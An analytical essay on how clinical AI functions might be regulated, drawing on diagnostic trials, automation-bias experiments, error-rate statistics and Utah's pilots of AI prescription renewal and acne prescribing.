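In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's researchers tested a diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, on real patients. Before an urgent care appointment, 100 adults described their symptoms to it while safety supervisors watched every conversation. The supervisors never had to stop one. That is encouraging, but 100 conversations without a serious problem are compatible with a true rate of such problems of up to about 3%, and every patient went on to see a clinician.

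### A device that worked in primary care

The best case for letting ordinary staff use an AI function alone comes from a task that most people can't do. Diabetes can damage the retina without the patient noticing, and a doctor needs special training to recognise the signs in a photograph. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the device IDx-DR at primary care clinics on 900 people with diabetes and no history of the eye disease. Clinic staff took the photographs, and the software reported whether the patient had more than mild disease. The researchers compared its answers with those of a specialist reading centre, which used more detailed images taken by certified photographers.

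| Measure | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of diseased patients detected (sensitivity) | Over 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Share of healthy patients correctly cleared (specificity) | Over 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Share of patients whose photographs it could read | | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% |

The trial met its targets, and in April 2018 the device became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that FDA authorised. The device missed about 25 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease. The confidence interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% target, so the true sensitivity could be somewhat lower than that.

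This trial was closer to a waiver study than Bean's was in that it used real patients and its results came from ordinary clinics. But its operators first had standardised training, whereas FDA wants operators in waiver studies to have only the printed instructions. The trial therefore supports use by trained non-specialists, which is closer to CLIA's moderate category than to its waiver.

The device has since come into use at more than 1,000 clinics, according to the manufacturer's count reported in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The paper adds that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which is unusual. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a randomised trial called ACCESS found that autonomous AI screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100%. These figures don't measure how often the device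 misses disease in everyday use.

The evidence of accuracy at scale is better for a rival system, EyeArt, which detected 95.7% of the cases that needed referral in a study of 30,405 consecutive screenings in England's national programme. The maker of IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, has tested a successor that works with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one lower-contrast image of each eye and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new study, which the company paid for at eight primary care sites in 2023 instead of assuming that the earlier results would carry over.

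The difference between the retinal device and the chatbots has little to do with how hard the task is for people, since an ordinary person would find it much harder to read a retina than to discuss a headache. The device takes one kind of input and can reject a bad photograph, and its result indicates whether staff should refer the patient. A chatbot's user has to supply the facts and then choose among the answers. Two cases can't prove that these features explain the results, but an authority could examine these features before release.

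### Whether experts catch the errors

If a function doesn't qualify for unsupervised use, an expert can check its output instead. This helps only if the expert notices the errors, and automation bias can prevent that.

*Augmentation or erosion* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

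| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. However, the AI was simulated and was wrong on 30% of cases, and few clinics would keep using a product with that error rate.

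Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases. Those who received advice containing deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower than those who received sound advice.

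Other experiments found less deference. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI system for reading lung tissue in which wrong advice led pathologists into error in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so its wrong advice misled them about 10% of the time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that specialists gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and corrected their own mistake with the AI's help in only 29. Under time pressure, they gave way no more often but made larger mistakes when they did.

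*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes experts defer to AI. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then could revise their answers after seeing the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With CORA's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

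In 48 cases the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. When none of CORA's sources seemed to support its answer, physicians kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, but when at least one seemed to, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, but they suggest that showing a system's sources, a common safeguard, can make its mistakes harder to catch. The physicians had committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, so a supervisor who sees the AI's answer first probably has less protection against its mistakes.

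Experts also reject good advice. Chanda's physicians adopted CORA's correct answer in only 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong. The paper's figures imply that CORA alone was right on about 168 of the 192 questions that three physicians had rated, or 87.5%. That is better than the physicians did with its help, though the comparison is rough because their figure covers all 320 questions. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes the same pattern in randomised trials of diagnosis and patient care, in which physicians working with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. All of these studies used written cases or examination questions, which suit a language model better than seeing a patient in person.

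Supervision in ordinary work is probably less thorough than in an experiment. In a survey of healthcare professionals, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, users said they checked an average of 70% of AI-drafted text, though most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. They may have skipped the parts least likely to be wrong, but the survey could not establish this. By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which physicians' notes showed no sign that they had copied the chatbot's assessments.

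These results weaken the case for expert supervision as a default, but they do not support a waiver. The earlier example of a doctor who checks 100 AI results a day assumed that she finds all ten errors. If she accepts a third of those errors, three or four a day reach patients with an expert's approval. Supervision could work better if the doctor recorded her own answer before seeing the AI's, but that would use up most of the time the AI was meant to save.

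### Basing a tier on measured error

An authority could decide whether to lift supervision by measuring errors with real users rather than by rating a task's difficulty, much as FDA does when a manufacturer applies for a waiver.

For an AI function, the study would need to test the AI alone, ordinary users with the AI, ordinary users without it, and an expert who checks its answers. Bean and colleagues tested the first three, and the experiments on physicians come close to the fourth. A function would qualify if users with the AI stayed within the accepted error rate and an expert's check would remove few of the remaining errors. The group without the AI shows whether people gain anything from using it, and Bean's chatbots would have failed on that comparison alone.

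The study would also need an equivalent of flex studies. Researchers could put the same case to the system several times and in different words, as Kelly and colleagues did with their groups of four questions, and count how often the advice changed.

Such a study can show that errors are uncommon far more easily than it can show they are very rare. If researchers observe no errors in *n* independent uses, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*.

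| Highest acceptable error rate | Uses needed without a single error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |

Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses for each group. If none had contained a mistake, that would have been enough to rule out an error rate above about 1 in 200. A study of that size could justify a waiver for a function whose errors rarely hurt anyone. But if half of a function's errors cause serious injury, the limit worked out earlier is 1 error in 50,000, and no ordinary trial could show that the function meets it.

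The retinal device misses about one diseased patient in eight, so it is far from such a limit. Using it without a specialist is easier to defend because many of its patients would otherwise go unscreened, and because doctors advise people with diabetes to have their eyes examined every year. The next exam may catch disease that the device missed, unless the device misses it again for the same reason.

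Ratings would still be useful for deciding what to study. A scorecard rewritten for AI, like the one applied earlier to a retinal device and a chatbot, could help an authority decide how large a trial to demand. The authority would then use the trial's results to decide whether to lift supervision.

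## How errors would be noticed once supervision is lifted

No trial of a practical size can rule out rare but serious errors, so some will be found only if somebody notices them after people have begun using an AI function on their own. The fifth premise of the argument for sorting AI functions as laboratory tests are sorted is that somebody will notice. The closest current test of this premise is in Utah, where AI systems renew prescriptions and, since October 2026, have issued new ones for acne. Physicians there check every prescription at first and fewer as each pilot goes on.

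### How Utah lets AI prescribe

State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can agree to suspend state rules for a company testing an AI product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each agreement covers one company, one product and a defined set of tasks. The agency that regulates the field must also sign, and for prescribing that is the state's Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts at most 12 months, and the office may extend it twice.

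Doctronic received the first medical agreement, and its system went live in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. The division agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice, and not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient. That promise is hard to reconcile with the office's assurance that the licensing standards for such physicians are "untouched". Patients keep their right to sue, and federal law and privacy rules still apply.

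In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether a prescribing system is a medical device that needs FDA's permission, since a state can't waive federal rules. FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). For now, state officials and the companies do most of the checking.

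A Doctronic renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle of her current medicine.
2. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network.
3. The AI asks about her condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests she should have had.
4. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the request to a physician.
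5. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The system may not start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the program permits 191 medicines and that the company left out injectables for safety. The list still contains drugs that can do serious harm, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The office has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate found in some headache pills.

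Nolla Health's system goes further by diagnosing acne and choosing the first treatment. It uses the patient's answers and photographs of their face, and it can select only from a fixed set of creams and gels. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The one-year pilot began in October 2026. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

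| | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | A physician approves each renewal for the first 250 patients | A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients |
| Second stage | Physicians review every renewal afterwards for the next 1,000 patients | Physicians review prescriptions afterwards, every day, until the pilot has covered 500 patients |
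| Third stage | Physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Physicians review a sample each week |

Other accounts of the stages differ. The office describes stricter terms for pilots like Nolla's, in which two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage and at least 10% are sampled monthly in the third. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in its second phase, but the agreement requires every case to be reviewed. A 10% sample would include about a tenth of the errors that a full review would cover.

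### The first results

Doctronic's results for its first five months came out in May 2026. The table shows the published percentages as cases per 100 requests, rounded to whole numbers.

| What the AI did | What the physicians thought | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72) | The first physician agreed | 66 |
| | The first physician wanted more information | 6 |
| Passed the request to a physician (28) | The physician agreed that this was right | 19 |
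| | The physician thought it too cautious | 9 |

A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it, compared with 91% after the first review alone. In about two of every 100 requests, the AI recommended a renewal that neither physician supported.

The rise from 91% to 97% is partly due to the method. Only the renewals that the first physician questioned went to a second one, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second physician might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first accepted. The office requires at least 95% agreement before pilots like Nolla's can leave the first stage. Doctronic would meet that requirement at 97% but not at 91%, so a threshold means little until someone specifies which disagreements count.

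The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient forgets to mention that another doctor has found kidney disease, and the AI never asks in a way that prompts her memory. The AI recommends renewal, the physician reads the same history and agrees, and both are wrong. Trained and untrained operators of the badly calibrated haemoglobin meter likewise agreed perfectly on false readings. Agreement measures how well the AI reasons from the history it gathered, so the history itself needs a separate check.

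The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

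These results describe an AI system working with a physician who had to approve every prescription. Any dangerous renewal she stopped could not become an incident, so the clean record shows little about what would happen without her. Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in its first phase and that the state had begun an independent review of the data, which had so far come from the company's own physicians.

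### The objections of medical bodies

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), who had learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it went live, signed a letter urging the state to suspend it at once. They argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They added that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office.

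The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, argued in a June letter to the board that agreement between the AI and physicians does not by itself establish safety. It asked for independent evidence on whether the system misses important problems, and for a way to report near misses as well as injuries. It also warned that physicians may trust the AI's recommendations too readily, and the experiments on automation bias support this concern.

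Doctronic had already addressed the board's concern in its original proposal. It said that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions, so the AI might take a fuller history than patients now get. The board described how clinicians ought to renew prescriptions, but the right comparison is with what would otherwise happen, including patients running out of medicine because they can't get an appointment.

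The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the state's pilot of AI prescription renewals should depend on access to patients' existing health records. It weighs the benefit of those records against the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. A control group would help more, because if physicians' ordinary renewals went through the same review, the state could see whether the AI made more or fewer mistakes than the physicians.

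### What staged review can detect

The 3 ÷ *n* rule for trials without a single error also shows how much a clean run of reviewed prescriptions proves.

| Cases reviewed without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors per 10,000 prescriptions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

If reviewers found no errors among Nolla's first 100 patients, the upper bound on its prescription error rate would still be about 3%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, where a mistake usually means irritated skin or a few wasted weeks, but it would be far too high for blood thinners. If reviewers found one error, the upper bound would rise to about 4.7%.

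These calculations hold only if the reviewed cases are a random sample of later ones. Doctronic's original plan made this doubtful, because 250 patients spread over 191 medicines is little more than one patient per medicine. If only ten of them had been taking a blood thinner, ten correct renewals would rule out only an error rate above 26% for that kind of drug. The office has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines moves to the second phase only after 250 prescriptions within that group. This lowers the bound for each group to 1.2%, although a particular drug within a group may still be rare.

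In the third stage, physicians see only a sample, so their chance of noticing an error depends on how likely the sample is to include one. The table uses an illustrative sample of 50 because the published accounts of Nolla's weekly review do not specify the sample size.

| True error rate | Chance that a sample of 50 contains at least one error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 92% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

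If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes ten errors a week, but a weekly sample of 50 will usually contain none of them. After six weeks the reviewers have a 95% chance of having seen at least one error. By then about 60 patients have had a wrong prescription. The reviewers also learn little about the error rate from seeing one error. At a true rate of 0.5%, which the authority might have accepted, a sample of 50 would contain at least one error 22% of the time.

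All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they miss a third, the chance of catching one in the sample of 50 falls from 39% to 28%, and the upper bound on the error rate after 500 clean cases rises from 0.6% to 0.9%. A small weekly sample is therefore likely to reveal that a system has broken down, but likely to miss that it has become slightly worse. Physicians could use the same hours better by reviewing every renewal of the riskiest drugs and a small share of the rest.

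The count should also start again when the system changes. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found so many of its referrals too cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the office has said it is in no hurry to reduce caution. A system tuned to approve more would accept borderline cases that it used to refer, and the earlier reviews contain no renewals of that kind. TechTarget also quotes the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello on "scope creep", in which vendors make significant changes after adoption that get less scrutiny than the original system did.

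### What reaches the regulators

Utah requires the companies to file monthly reports on how often physicians agreed with the AI, how many cases it referred and what users complained about. In pilots like Nolla's, they must also report any severe adverse event within 24 hours. Filing that report pauses the autonomous service, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. This rule gives the state a quick way to restore supervision, and waived laboratory sites face nothing comparable.

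Noticing an error depends on someone connecting the harm to the prescription. Doctronic has to report only the bad outcomes it becomes aware of. A man whose blood pressure pill is slowly damaging his kidneys may go to hospital, where a doctor changes his medicine and has no reason to contact Doctronic. His pharmacist has seen only an ordinary refill. The licensing board's example, a patient who stays for years on a poor treatment, is even harder to notice because there is no single event that anyone would report.

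Federal reporting rules also cover AI products that FDA regulates as medical devices. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, as well as malfunctions that could cause them, usually within 30 days of learning of the event. Hospitals must also report such deaths and serious injuries, while doctors' offices and patients may report voluntarily. FDA publishes the reports, and a maker that finds a fault may have to recall the product.

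Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about devices that use AI for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged that the AI might have contributed to the reported problem in 108 of them (25%), and that another 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell. Staff who write a report usually know that the patient got a wrong result, but often can't know whether the software, the scanner or a person caused it.

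Recalls give a somewhat clearer signal. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 authorised devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls suggest that users or makers find some faults quickly. But a device may have no recalls because it is reliable or because nobody has looked closely, and neither study could count unreported errors. The maker of LeadCare knew about the device's fault long before reporting it.

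The federal duties apply only to devices. If a prescribing system or a general chatbot falls outside that category, its maker does not have to file these reports, and the public relies on whatever reporting the state's agreement requires.

### Known samples and outside cases

Laboratories that run non-waived tests use quality control and proficiency testing, which can reveal errors before anyone complains. An AI equivalent would need cases with agreed answers, which are easy to write for some functions.

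Lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on Doctronic's list, can harm a fetus. In one test case, a 34-year-old woman could ask for a renewal and mention, while answering another question, that her period is two months late. The system should refer her to a physician. A tester could vary her wording, delay the clue until late in the conversation, or have her deny being pregnant when first asked. For acne, the test cases would be photographs that several dermatologists had graded, including some showing acne severe enough that the system must refuse them.

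| Laboratory check | Equivalent for an AI function | Who could run it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control sample | Stored cases with known answers, run daily and after every update | The company | It may choose cases that the system already passes |
| Proficiency testing | New cases from outside, disguised as ordinary requests | A body that the state approves | Physicians may disagree about the right answer |
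| Split sample | A real request that also goes to a physician who has the full medical record and has not seen the AI's answer | An independent clinic | It uses up physicians' time |

The split sample would address the weakness in Doctronic's results. A physician with the full record can see kidney disease that the patient forgot to mention. A physician who has not seen the AI's answer is also less likely to defer to it.

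Outside test cases work only if the company can't recognise them. Doctronic verifies each patient's identity and looks for their prescriptions in Surescripts, so a testing body would need convincing identities and prescription records. The cases would also have to be new each time, because a developer could train the system on old ones. Written patients may be easier for the system than real ones. In Bean's trial, simulated patients and real people did well on different scenarios, so a programme might need actors or volunteers to hold some of the conversations.

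A more basic difficulty is that physicians disagree. Doctronic's reviewers often differed on whether a renewal needed more information. A programme could have a panel answer each case independently and drop the cases on which the panel split, much as laboratory programmes discard extreme answers before calculating a target. Only clear cases would remain, so the programme would test whether the system avoids plain mistakes but not how well it judges close calls. The programme should also grade companies against the panel rather than against one another, since several products may run on the same model and share its faults.

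AI software is easier to check than laboratory tests in one respect. A pregnancy strip can go wrong differently in each clinic, so a testing programme has to check the sites one by one. Every Doctronic patient uses the same software, so one outside body could test it for all of them, using thousands of cases. Patients' phones and cameras still differ, which matters more for acne photographs than for typed answers.

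Utah has part of this in place. Independent auditors and academic health organisations are to review its pilots' decision logs and try to break their safeguards, and future applicants will face outside technical tests before approval. Planted cases can test for a danger that may come up once in 5,000 conversations, which logs could miss because they cover only the patients the system happened to meet. Someone would have to pay for planted cases. Penn LDI reports that Herman and his colleagues, who proposed laboratory law as a model for hospitals' AI, acknowledged that how to fund such oversight was an open question.

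### Licensing AI as a practitioner

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the model society uses for doctors is a better one. He told Perrone that Utah has crossed a threshold by "giving something that is not human a medical license", whatever officials call it. Bressman does not oppose AI prescribing. According to TechTarget, he argues that as AI tools work more like clinicians, medicine needs common standards for deciding when a tool is ready to practise.

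A doctor qualifies by passing examinations and then treating patients under supervision for years. An AI system could qualify in the same way, starting with written and simulated cases, moving to real patients with a physician approving each decision, and working alone only after building a good record. FDA's idea of testing generative devices for competence, as examiners test doctors, is consistent with this approach.

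| | Waiving a product | Licensing a practitioner |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority judges | One product for one stated use | General competence in a field |
| Evidence | Studies of misuse and of untrained users | Examinations, then supervised practice |
| What it permits | The stated use and nothing else | Whatever good practice allows |
| Duties afterwards | Follow the instructions | Keep up standards, and answer to a board |
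| When something goes wrong | The government can withdraw the waiver | The board can restrict or remove the licence |

Licensing suits systems whose uses nobody can list in advance. An authority can't write a package insert for a chatbot that discusses every symptom, but it has long licensed people who do so. However, passing an examination is weaker evidence of competence for an AI model than for a doctor. A doctor who can manage a rare hormonal disease can almost certainly read a label, so examiners need to test only a sample of her skills. AI models fail more unevenly, and a model that passes hard examinations may still miscount the pills in a photograph.

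A doctor with a bad habit harms her own patients, and colleagues who share their care may notice, but an AI system repeats its mistake with every patient who fits the pattern, across the state and on the same day. Supervised practice would therefore have to cover many more cases than a doctor's training does, though an AI system can get through them much faster.

Licensing also threatens doctors with the loss of their livelihood. That threat can't work on software, so the penalty must fall on a company or a person. Utah attaches a licensed physician's name to every AI prescription and requires the company to carry insurance or cover the risk itself. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not settled whether the company would be held responsible for a mistake as a doctor is, mostly because nobody had yet asked them to.

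Utah's pilots combine the two models. The list of medicines and the ban on changing doses resemble a waiver's stated use, while the move from full review to sampling resembles a doctor's training. This lets the state limit the damage while it collects evidence, but it doesn't settle who should license a system that works everywhere. Doctronic has spoken to regulators in Arizona, and Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes for suspending rules. If each state counted its own first 250 patients, the company could repeat the early stages many times without anyone combining the results into a sample large enough to reveal a rare error.

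Licensing boards also learn of bad doctors largely through complaints, so a licence alone would leave slow and invisible harms undetected. Doctors partly make up for this because they see their patients again. A prescribing AI could do the same, since its patients have to come back when the medicine runs out, and Doctronic's system already asks about side effects and new illnesses at each renewal. If an outside reviewer also received those answers, matched with the earlier decision, the reviewer might notice within 90 days a hospital stay that nobody had connected to the prescription.
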